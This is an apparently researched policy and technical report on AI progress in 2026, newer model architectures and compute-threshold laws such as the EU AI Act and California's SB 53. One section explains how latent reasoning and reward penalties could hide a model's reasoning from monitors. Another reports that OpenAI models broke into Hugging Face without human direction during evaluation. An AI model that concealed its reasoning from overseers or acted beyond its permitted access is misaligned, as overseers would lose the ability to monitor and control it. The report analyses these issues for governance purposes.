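Anthropic's later figure includes its unreleased November model. With released models only, it is around 10%. These are rough calculations from a few data points, and the percentages also depend on how predictable each company's code is. Still, the companies' recent rates are similar. OpenAI's loss fell notably slowly before 2026. One would expect this pattern if part of OpenAI's break was a return to the pace it could have kept all along.

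Larger training runs explain less of the gains at Anthropic, which trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan attributes most of the gains to algorithmic progress, a term that usually includes both data and architecture.

If the backlog explanation is right, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly once the company has caught up. The unreleased model's loss is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, so there is no sign of a slowdown yet. But the trend looks steeper than it is, because the unreleased model is dated by its evaluation and released models by their launch.

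#### New data or a measurement problem

Better data would also lower the loss, and a larger share of code in the training mix would lower it on this test in particular. Raschka mentions choosing how much code to include as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves pretraining. Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. OpenAI acknowledges that it has little held-out data.

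Don't Worry About the Vase also raises a concern about a change of tokenizer. OpenAI moved to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for this. This was two years too early to cause the 2026 break, but it could make the plateau before the break look flatter. If the new tokens contained 5% more text on average, the same quality of prediction would give a 5% higher loss per token. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then correspond to about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale, a clear improvement on 0.91. Under that assumption, the acceleration would be closer to four times than seven.

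So measurement could explain part of the ratio but is unlikely to explain the whole break. Ivanov's results suggest that the type of text matters little, and Anthropic's loss, on a different codebase, also fell faster in 2026.

#### AI-assisted research

By 2026 AI systems were doing a growing share of the research at both companies. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that this extra labour had already about doubled the pace of progress. He also thinks that some of the recent acceleration came from progress becoming easier, as it did with RL. If AI labour explains less of the acceleration than he estimates, easier progress must explain more.

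A doubling would not produce a sevenfold break, so AI assistance can be at most one of several causes. Pachocki also thinks an avalanche of pretraining advances like the one in mathematics could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027, which suggests that he does not think the 2026 fall was it.

Whether AI helped find an improvement is a separate question from whether the improvement changed the training or the architecture, because an AI system could equally well find a cleaner dataset, a better optimizer or a new kind of layer.

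#### Architecture and training remain mixed together

The best-supported explanation for OpenAI's break is that the company applied two years of delayed research all at once and used larger training runs, and that the way it measured the break exaggerated it somewhat. But the delayed research could include every kind of change. Neither company has published the size, data or detailed design of the base models behind these curves, or an ablation that separates the effects of the changes. Public information therefore doesn't show how much of the 2026 improvement in loss came from architecture and how much from training.

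Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would show how much of the fall came from scale, but not how much of the rest came from data and how much from architecture. To separate those two, OpenAI would have to train GPT-4o's architecture on its 2026 data. Patel and Han ran a similar test with old recipes and new text, at a tiny fraction of the size.

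## Redesigns since the Transformer: mixture-of-experts, sparse attention and hidden reasoning

The best evidence on recent redesigns comes from developers who publish their designs. Most of these designs are Transformers with one part replaced. In several cases, the developer also trained a closely matched model with the older part, and comparing the two shows whether the redesign made the model more capable or only reduced the computing power it needs.

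### Mixture-of-experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the small network that follows attention in a Transformer layer with many such networks, called experts. It handles each token in three steps:

1. A router, itself a small learned part of the layer, gives every expert a score for this token.
2. It picks the few experts with the highest scores.
3. Only those experts process the token, and the layer combines their outputs.

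The model therefore has two sizes. Its total parameters determine how much memory it needs, and its active parameters, the ones it uses for a given token, determine how much computation it needs. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Ling-mini-beta, a model from the Chinese company Ant Group. The router in each of its expert layers picks 12 of 384 experts for each token, and one more expert processes every token. The model has 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active.

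The mixture-of-experts model Ling-mini-beta and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters were each trained on a trillion tokens. Training took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP for Ling-mini-beta and 3.7 × 10^22 for the dense model. Their final losses were within 0.01 of each other, and Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 on a broad set of tests, compared with 44.0 for the dense model. The redesign was thus worth slightly more than a sevenfold increase in compute. The models' skills differed, though, with Ling-mini-beta scoring 16 points higher on one programming test and 12 points lower on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

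To find out how the saving changes with scale, Tian and colleagues trained over 300 models and fitted a formula to the compute-equivalent gain. For a design with about 3% of its experts active, the formula works out to roughly

gain = 7.2 × (C / 10^22)^0.1,

or 2.9x at 10^18 FLOP, 4.5x at 10^20 and 7.2x at 10^22. (The paper does not give the bases of its logarithms, so these figures use the bases that reproduce its own predictions.) The gain grows with compute, but much more slowly than the Transformer's lead over the LSTM. It also suggests that the 2x Gundlach and colleagues took from the literature is too low for large models.

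*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro et al., 2025) reports over 280 experiments with a simpler design that sends each token to a single expert. In these experiments too, the saving rose with compute and with the number of experts. The results show that a mixture-of-experts model needs a different training plan from a dense model. With 10^20 FLOP, the best dense model has 1.7 billion parameters and trains on 9.7 billion tokens, while the best model with 32 experts has 0.67 billion active parameters and trains on 24.9 billion tokens.

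A comparison that gives both designs the same data can therefore mislead. Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the advantage of mixture-of-experts fades in larger models, but Tian and colleagues attribute this to a fixed dataset that left the larger models undertrained. Tests on small prototypes can also mislead. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), every mixture-of-experts model with 10 or 20 million active parameters did worse than a dense one when trained on the usual amount of data for its size. With 5 to 20 times as much data, mixture-of-experts models did better.

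Counting FLOP also makes mixture-of-experts models look more efficient than they are. Sending tokens to different experts leaves chips idle, and in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), models with 32 experts took 1.69 times as many GPU-hours as dense models with the same nominal compute. Mixture-of-experts models need more memory too. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculate that for a training budget of 10^23 FLOP, a dense model is the best choice if it has to run on a 24 GB graphics card, while a model with 32 or more experts is better on a machine with 640 GB.

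None of these studies found a sudden new ability. A mixture-of-experts model behaves much like a dense model trained with several times the compute, so a review rule based on training FLOP will rank it below an equally capable dense model.

### Sparse attention: a near-controlled test

Full attention compares each token with every earlier one, which becomes expensive in long texts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which DeepSeek released in September 2025, adds a small component called an indexer that decides which earlier tokens are worth the full comparison. It gives each earlier token s a relevance score for the current token t,

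I(t, s) = Σ_j w_j · ReLU(q_j · k_s),

where j runs over the indexer's heads, q_j and k_s are its own queries and keys, w_j is a weight that depends on the current token, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Full attention then covers only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. At the end of a 128K-token text, that is one token in 64.

DeepSeek built the model from the weights of its predecessor, V3.1-Terminus. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek first froze the network and trained only the indexer, to imitate the existing attention. It then switched on the selection and trained all the weights on another 944 billion tokens. DeepSeek aligned the two models' training configurations so that comparing them would show the effect of sparse attention. The table gives all 14 published scores, which are percentages except for Codeforces, a programming-contest rating. The last two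 rows compare running costs, with V3.2-Exp set to 1.

| Test | V3.1-Terminus | V3.2-Exp | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 85.0 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 80.7 | 79.9 | −0.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 21.7 | 19.8 | −1.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 74.9 | 74.1 | −0.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 88.4 | 89.3 | +0.9 |
| HMMT 2025 | 86.1 | 83.6 | −2.5 |
| Codeforces | 2046 | 2121 | +75 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 76.1 | 74.5 | −1.6 |
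| BrowseComp | 38.5 | 40.1 | +1.6 |
| BrowseComp-zh | 45.0 | 47.9 | +2.9 |
| SimpleQA (with tools) | 96.8 | 97.1 | +0.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 68.4 | 67.8 | −0.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Terminal-bench | 36.7 | 37.7 | +1.0 |
| Cost of reading a token at 128K | about 3.5 | 1 | |
| Cost of writing a token at 128K | 6–7 | 1 | |

Seven of V3.2-Exp's scores were higher than its predecessor's, six were lower and one was the same. The average change across the 13 percentage scores was −0.1 points. Any harm from sparse attention should be clearest on long texts, but V3.2-Exp scored four points higher than its predecessor on AA-LCR, an outside test of reasoning over long documents.

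The match was not perfect, because V3.1-Terminus never had the extra 944 billion tokens of training, about 6% of DeepSeek-V3's original pretraining. That training may have made up for a small loss from the redesign. In November 2025, DeepSeek also found an error in the indexer of its public demonstration code that could degrade the model's performance, so outsiders who ran that code may have underrated the model.

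The cost figures come from The Decoder's *Deepseek slashes API prices by up to 75 percent*. Costs fell by much less than a factor of 64 because the indexer still scores every earlier token and the rest of the network does as much work as before. The Stack reports that DeepSeek also cut its price for output by 75%, to $0.42 per million tokens, and halved its price for new input to $0.28. But DeepSeek made the same cuts for customers who stayed on V3.1-Terminus, so the price is a poor measure of what the redesign saved.

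V3.2-Exp therefore changed the design substantially with almost no change in ability. The final DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, kept the same architecture but was much more capable. Its post-training cost more than 10% as much as pretraining and used over 1,800 task environments. DeepSeek reports that the resulting model performed comparably to GPT-5. A variant trained only on reasoning data, with a weaker penalty on long answers, reached gold-medal level in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

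The redesign may still have contributed indirectly. DeepSeek says the amount of compute ordinary attention needs for long texts is an obstacle to effective post-training. When long answers take less compute, the same budget allows more reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek's later models don't allow such a clean comparison. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes new attention, new connections between layers, a different optimizer and more than twice as much pretraining text as V3. At a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro uses only 27% of V3.2's computation per token, although it has more active parameters. The base model of the smaller V4-Flash beats V3.2's on most tests, but the published scores don't show which change was responsible. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a base model about as good as V4-Pro's with a third of the total parameters and a quarter of the active ones. V4.1-Flash has another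 new architecture and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek attributes part of the improvement to better data.

### Hybrids of attention and recurrent layers

Some recent models bring back a form of recurrence. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, took Olmo 3, an open Transformer with 7 billion parameters, and replaced three quarters of its attention layers with a recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet. Each head in such a layer keeps a table of numbers S of fixed size and updates it at every token:

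S_t = α_t · S_(t−1) · (I − 2β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ

y_t = S_t q_t

The factor α_t, between 0 and 1, fades old memories. The bracket (where I is the identity matrix) weakens, erases or reverses the value stored under the key k_t, depending on β_t. The last term stores the new value v_t under that key, and the layer uses the query q_t to read the table. Unlike an LSTM, the layer applies no nonlinear function between one state and the next, so a computer can process many positions in parallel during training.

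Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's MMLU score with 49% fewer training tokens and its loss on web text with 35% fewer. These are gains of about 2x and 1.5x in token efficiency. The comparison is close but not exact, because the hybrid has slightly more parameters and a few training settings differ. The table compares the models at later stages.

| Stage and test | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Base model: mathematics | 59.8 | 61.2 |
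| Base model: code | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Base model: MMLU Pro | 36.6 | 43.1 |
| Finding information in 64K tokens (RULER) | 70.9 | 76.9 |
| Fine-tuned on reasoning: MMLU | 74.9 | 80.5 |
| Fine-tuned on reasoning: AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 55.2 |

Merrill and colleagues also report a RULER score of 85.0 for the hybrid, but for that result they changed how they adapted the model to long texts. With Olmo 3's method, the gain is 6 points instead of 14. The hybrid scored lower than Olmo 3 on AIME, perhaps because they had designed the post-training data for Olmo 3.

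They also ran a stricter test with models of up to about a billion parameters, in which only the architecture differed. From the results, they project that a hybrid needs 1.3 times fewer tokens than a Transformer at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times fewer at 70 billion. The uncertainty is large. At 10^22 FLOP, the hybrid's predicted loss is 0.042 lower than the Transformer's, with a 95% interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

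On an artificial task, however, the redesign brought a new ability. The model had to follow a set of pointers as they changed and then use them to look up a stored bit. Transformers and purely recurrent models got worse as the task got longer, while the hybrid stayed essentially perfect. Merrill and colleagues prove that hybrids can express some problems of this type that neither kind of layer can express alone. They suggest this explains the faster learning on ordinary text. But in one of their own experiments, a version of the recurrent layer that should be less expressive learned almost as well, which counts against that explanation.

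Hybrids are already used at large scale, mainly to save memory. According to SGLang, a project that makes software for running language models, Kimi K3 uses full attention in only 24 of its 93 layers. A million-token request takes about 27 GB of memory on each GPU, compared with about 105 GB if every layer used full attention.

### Hidden reasoning

Mixture-of-experts, sparse attention and hybrid layers all leave a reasoning model writing out its steps in words. Latent reasoning removes the words. At each position, a Transformer's last layer produces a hidden state, a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers. Normally the model converts this into a probability for every token, picks one, and takes that token's vector as its next input. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) points out that this step discards whatever else the hidden state represented, such as a second plausible way to continue.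 One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits of information, while 4,000 numbers of 16 bits each could hold up to 64,000. (Later positions can still use attention to reach the earlier layers' work, so the loss is not total.)

A latent-reasoning model skips the choice of a token. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes the process as

h_t = F(x, e_1, …, e_t)

e_(t+1) = g(h_t),

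where x is the question, F the Transformer, h_t the hidden state and e_(t+1) the next input. The function g either passes the hidden state on unchanged or applies a small learned conversion. After a set number of these steps, the model writes its answer in ordinary text. Coconut, a well-known example, learns this in stages, as training replaces more and more of the written reasoning with vectors. Another, CODI, learns to compress its own written reasoning into vectors.

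Hidden reasoning counts as an architectural change because it connects the last layer to the first layer at the next position. But it needs no new type of layer, so a reviewer who looked only at the list of layers would miss it.

*The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, reports that Coconut's vectors can represent several lines of reasoning at once, so the model can explore alternatives before choosing one. Researchers have also extended the method to questions about images. Others doubt that the vectors contribute as much as claimed. *The Weight of Silence*, a study of chess, argues that the model's play comes from its trained weights, not from the vectors used as a scratchpad.

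None of this amounts to a jump in general ability, and the strongest open models still reason in text. *DeepSeek-V4* credits its results on hard reasoning tests to more reasoning tokens. One likely obstacle to hidden reasoning is that it is hard to train with reinforcement learning. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes models that generate their vectors deterministically, so every attempt at a question goes through the same hidden steps. GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1, trains a model by comparing different attempts, and in these models only the final written answers would differ.

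### Readability as a ground for review

Latent reasoning matters for safety even if it never improves a model's scores. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) ask developers to consider how their design choices affect people's ability to read a model's reasoning. Written reasoning lets a monitor look for signs that a model intends to misbehave. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites evidence that a model must write out its steps to succeed at sufficiently hard tasks, which makes the steps difficult to conceal. A latent-reasoning model could take those steps in vectors that nobody can read as text.

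Korbak and colleagues included researchers from OpenAI (among them Pachocki), Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Their signatures do not bind their employers, and public commitments by these companies to keep reasoning readable are hard to find. Developers of other redesigns have not always checked for side effects. Merrill and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that they did not consider how the switch to a hybrid affects safety.

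Researchers are working on substitutes for the missing text. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) tries to detect misaligned reasoning in the vectors, and *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* measures how closely the vectors correspond to written steps. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) trains a model to put its hidden reasoning into words afterwards. But this explanation is also a trained output, so it could read well without describing what the vectors did.

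Suppose a developer has two models with equal scores and equal training compute, one that reasons in text and one that reasons in vectors. A rule based on scores or compute would treat them alike, although a monitor that reads reasoning would work only on the first. This is a good argument for a narrow architecture trigger, limited to designs that move reasoning out of text. V3.2-Exp changed how attention works but still wrote its reasoning out, so it would not need review on this ground.

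The main objection is that training can also make reasoning unreadable without any change to the architecture. R1-Zero began mixing languages under reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek now rewards V3.2 for keeping to one language. More subtly, if the reward penalizes suspicious statements in the reasoning, training favours attempts that omit them, whether or not the behaviour has changed. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* lists both latent reasoning and changes to RL rewards as ways to lose readable reasoning.

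It proposes measuring readability directly, by having a capable language model grade the written reasoning for legibility (how easily a reader can follow it) and coverage (how much of the reasoning behind the answer it contains). A developer could run this check after every round of training and catch a decline that an architecture trigger would miss. The grades are only proxies, since reasoning that looks clear and complete can still be unfaithful. They are also available only after training, whereas a developer who plans to use latent reasoning knows beforehand that there will be no text to grade.

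## Compute thresholds: 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP as triggers

Developers know before training roughly how much compute a model will take, and legislators have relied on that number more than any other to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California and New York set theirs at 10^26. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP.

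### The European Union: a presumption at 10^25

The EU AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose AI models, including large language models, and places further duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which regulators presume once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. It also includes reinforcement learning, because the Act's preamble counts any activity meant to enhance the model before deployment.

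The developer counts its own training compute and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it, which can happen before training begins. It may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Unless the Commission agrees, the developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

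A model below 10^25 FLOP can still fall into the class. The Commission can designate one on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria that include benchmark results, autonomy, the size of the training data and the number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new act of parliament, and the Act mentions algorithmic improvements as a reason for doing so. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the Act did not change the threshold.

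### California and New York: a definition at 10^26

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the definitions reproduced by the California Department of Technology, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, because the definition includes compute it intends to use. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

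Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report and notify California's Office of Emergency Services of safety incidents, according to the National Law Review. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and send the office their assessments of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. Developers must report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

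These are mainly disclosure duties. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, developers have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but the law sets no standard for what they do about them. "Catastrophic" here means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate a model. A model is not a frontier model if its developer used fewer than 10^26 operations to train it, however capable it is. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions, but only the Legislature can change them.

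New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53, with the same 10^26 FLOP threshold and a similar focus on companies with revenue above $500 million. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and repeat violations can cost $3 million. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered some models below the threshold, including those made by distillation (training a new model on a frontier model's outputs) if the compute cost more than $5 million. The amendments then rewrote the definitions to follow California's.

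Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's choices therefore matter elsewhere. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists which companies California's law should cover among the questions the state still has to settle.

### Federal action

The 10^26 threshold came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above it. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His own order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers consult the government before releasing a model, according to a newsletter from the consultancy FGS Global (2026).

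Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override state AI laws for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but thinks overriding state laws would make it harmful on balance. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reports that Anthropic also asked Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a rigorous federal one.

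In November Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act, which would set a federal minimum, and other members of Congress announced a SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, thought either bill might pass but that quick federal legislation was unlikely. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that a Justice Department task force is targeting state AI laws, including California's. For now, only the state laws and the EU Act have a binding compute threshold.

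### The original case for counting compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the fullest case for these rules in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that compute is the best available first filter because it correlates with capability and risk, and because a developer can calculate it easily and early, whereas benchmark scores are available only after training. Large runs are also expensive, so a high threshold exempts small companies and universities.

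Another advantage of compute thresholds is that outsiders can check them, since a large run needs many chips and often a cloud provider. If an H100 GPU performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 of them three months, and a cluster of that size is hard to hide. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 3,200 GPUs for the same period, which are much easier to rent without attracting attention.

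Heim and Koessler propose using the threshold to decide which models regulators should examine, and then using evaluations to decide what the developer must do. They do not claim that compute measures danger. On that view, if a model crosses the threshold and turns out to be harmless, its developer has only had to do some paperwork and testing. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is the more serious error, because nobody is required to examine it.

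The eight GPT-3 models support the correlation between training compute and capability, but they had the same design and were trained on the same amount of text. A regulator has to compare models from different companies and years, which differ in both.

### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, concludes in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds, as governments have implemented them, are shortsighted and likely to fail. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, and that nobody can predict well which abilities will appear at which scale.

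One of her examples compares Falcon 180B, from 2023, with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, from 2024. The smaller model performs better, although by the usual approximation it took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24. A year of progress more than made up for a fivefold difference in compute.

Hooker also objects that counting training compute leaves out much of what makes a system capable, such as better data, tools and longer reasoning, and that the counting rules are vague. It is unclear, for example, how much of a large model's training compute should count toward a small model distilled from it. She recommends thresholds that change as the field does, separate limits for areas such as biology, and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

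Both sides accept that compute is a rough proxy, but they disagree about how often a compute threshold misses something important. Hooker's examples did not settle that in 2024. Falcon and the small Llama were both far below 10^25 FLOP, and few people thought either was dangerous. The comparison showed that ranking models by compute was unreliable, but it did not identify a frontier model that a law had missed.

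### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some considerably less, including models that had advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. He attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and said that progress could speed up further, even without much larger runs, as AI systems do more of the research.

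According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread about the disclosure, McCandlish clarified the same day that the figure includes post-training and RL, not just pretraining. The figure can therefore be compared fairly with SB 53's definition.

Anthropic gave no figures for individual models, and "most" allows for exceptions. In the forum thread, Vladimir Nesov guesses that training the largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 FLOP, that Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that some earlier Opus models took less. If he is right, SB 53 covers Anthropic's strongest models but misses the tier just below. That gap is serious, but smaller than if the law missed the strongest models too.

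Anthropic had made a similar disclosure in 2025, when it told the academic Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a passage that Willison quotes. It added that future models would be much bigger. More than a year later, most of its new models were still below 10^26 FLOP.

Anthropic benefits from a reputation for efficiency, and it had just sold shares to the public. But McCandlish used the disclosure to argue for a rule that he expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described 10^26 as a starting point. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed rules for models above 10^25 FLOP from companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

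### The Hugging Face incident

McCandlish also said that relying on 10^26 FLOP alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation. Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke into the platform without human direction while OpenAI was evaluating them. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged responsibility for an "unprecedented cyber incident" and that Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent by OpenAI.

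The example is hard to verify because IT之家 gives no compute figure for either OpenAI model, and McCandlish accepts that Anthropic does not know how much compute other developers use. If each model was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would have excluded the incident, because SB 53's reporting duty applies only to incidents that involve a frontier model.

SB 53 might not have required a report even if the models were above the threshold. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The main exception is a model that deceives its own developer to escape control, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. A break-in that injured nobody could easily fall outside this definition. Lowering the threshold would not change that, so California would also need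 to broaden the definition. A November 2026 report for Governor Gavin Newsom recommends expanding incident reporting.

### How long a fixed threshold lasts

Suppose a model today takes C FLOP to train, and the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of k each year. After t years, a developer can match the model with C/k^t. A threshold T stops covering that level of ability when C/k^t = T, which gives

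t = log(C/T) / log k.

This example sets C to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the figure Nesov uses for Fable 5 in one of his calculations. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, which makes k about 2.7. In Tillman's calculation at constant compute, efficiency doubles every 13 months, which makes k about 1.9.

| Threshold | k = 2.7 | k = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 13 months | 21 months |
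| 10^25 FLOP | 41 months | 64 months |

So within about two years, a developer could build a model as capable as Fable 5 without reaching California's threshold. Lowering the threshold tenfold would delay this by 28 months at the faster rate and 43 months at the slower one, whatever the value of C. Given Ho and colleagues' confidence interval alone, the 13 months could be anywhere from 7 to 23.

Both rates are based on how well models predict text, and neither includes the benefit of post-training. Another gain like the roughly 10x that Epoch AI estimated for o1 would cut the requirement from 3 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a single step. Nesov guesses that the pretraining methods that arrived in 2026 are worth about 3x. If that is right, a developer using them could already match Fable 5 with about 10^26 FLOP.

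A fixed threshold can cover too many models and still miss capable ones. As companies buy more chips, they will train more models above 10^26 FLOP, including some that are unremarkable by then.

### Lower thresholds

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably cover many of the Claude models that McCandlish described, though nobody outside Anthropic can say how many without compute figures for each model. It would also cover models from other developers. Training with 10^25 FLOP would cost around $16 million at the efficiency of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining and $2 per GPU hour. Plenty of companies can afford that, which is a good reason to combine the 10^25 threshold with a minimum company size, as Anthropic suggests.

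The lower threshold would still miss some strong models. DeepSeek-V3.2, which its developer rates as comparable to GPT-5, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, including the training added after V3. That is less than half the European threshold. The European Commission could designate such a model on other grounds, but California has no way to do so.

Lower limits also weaken the argument that large runs are easy to find. In the forum thread, backslashN worries about international agreements that depend on monitoring big computing clusters. One such agreement, the proposed Plan A, would let developers share algorithmic advances openly, assuming that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If dangerous models need less compute than Plan A's planners assumed, smaller and less visible clusters become a risk sooner. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concludes that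 a pause under such an agreement could not last as long.

Nesov replies that this depends on where dangerous abilities begin. If they begin at the level of Fable 5, a developer using the newest methods would still need about 10^26 FLOP, and therefore a large cluster.

### Adjustable thresholds

If regulators can adjust the threshold, they can follow the evidence instead of guessing how fast efficiency will improve. California's 2024 *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have let a state agency set the compute thresholds by regulation from 2027, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which takes longer. Moses explains that California bills usually take effect the following January unless two thirds of legislators vote for an earlier date. A change recommended by January 2027 would therefore normally apply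 from January 2028. By then, at Ho and colleagues' rate, a given ability would need little more than a third as much compute as in January 2027.

Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. One that always covers the largest few per cent of training runs, in the spirit of Hooker's moving thresholds, would rise as companies buy more chips, and regulators would see the newest abilities first. But a threshold meant to cover a fixed level of danger has to fall as training becomes more efficient. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be just as dangerous after ten companies had built its equal, and by then all ten models might be below a rising threshold.

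The Department of Technology must also consider whether developers can tell early that a rule will cover them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold gives developers early notice. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that outsiders would struggle to verify compute, since specialists who followed these models closely had the numbers wrong. Nesov had estimated that Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 low-precision operations and now thinks that several took less than a third of that. Laboratories usually keep these figures secret from competitors, and SB 53 puts duties only on developers. CSIS notes that SB 1047 would also have put duties on companies that provide computing power, whose records could have served as a check.

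### Counting inference

Longer reasoning can make a model more capable, but neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act counts inference compute toward its threshold, so another proposal is to include it.

A model's total inference compute would be a poor measure of its ability, however, because it depends on the number of users. A popular homework helper could cross the threshold well before a much stronger model that only a laboratory's own staff could use. The compute a model can spend on a single task is more informative, but users can raise it after release by asking for longer reasoning or running many copies. The developer also cannot state it before training begins, so counting it would lose the main advantage of a compute threshold. Evaluators can account for inference more easily by giving a model a large compute budget when they test it.

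### Regulating the developer

The remaining option is to attach duties to companies. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), with spending on AI research and development as one possible test. A company's accounts are harder to dispute than the FLOP count of a single run, and the company cannot escape the rule by training more efficiently. Duties could also cover unreleased models and the company's use of AI in its own research. McCandlish wants regulators to look at how much AI is accelerating research as well as the size of individual runs, and a company-wide rule suits that better than a per-run threshold does.

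SB 53 already relies partly on company size, since its heaviest duties fall on companies with large revenue. But a company must first train a model above 10^26 FLOP for these duties to apply, and several of them cover only its frontier models. Anthropic's proposal also combines a compute test with company size. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, treats 10^26 FLOP as one of six signs of a company's scale, alongside a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, and more than 500 employees working on it. It adds a separate test of what the company's systems can do.

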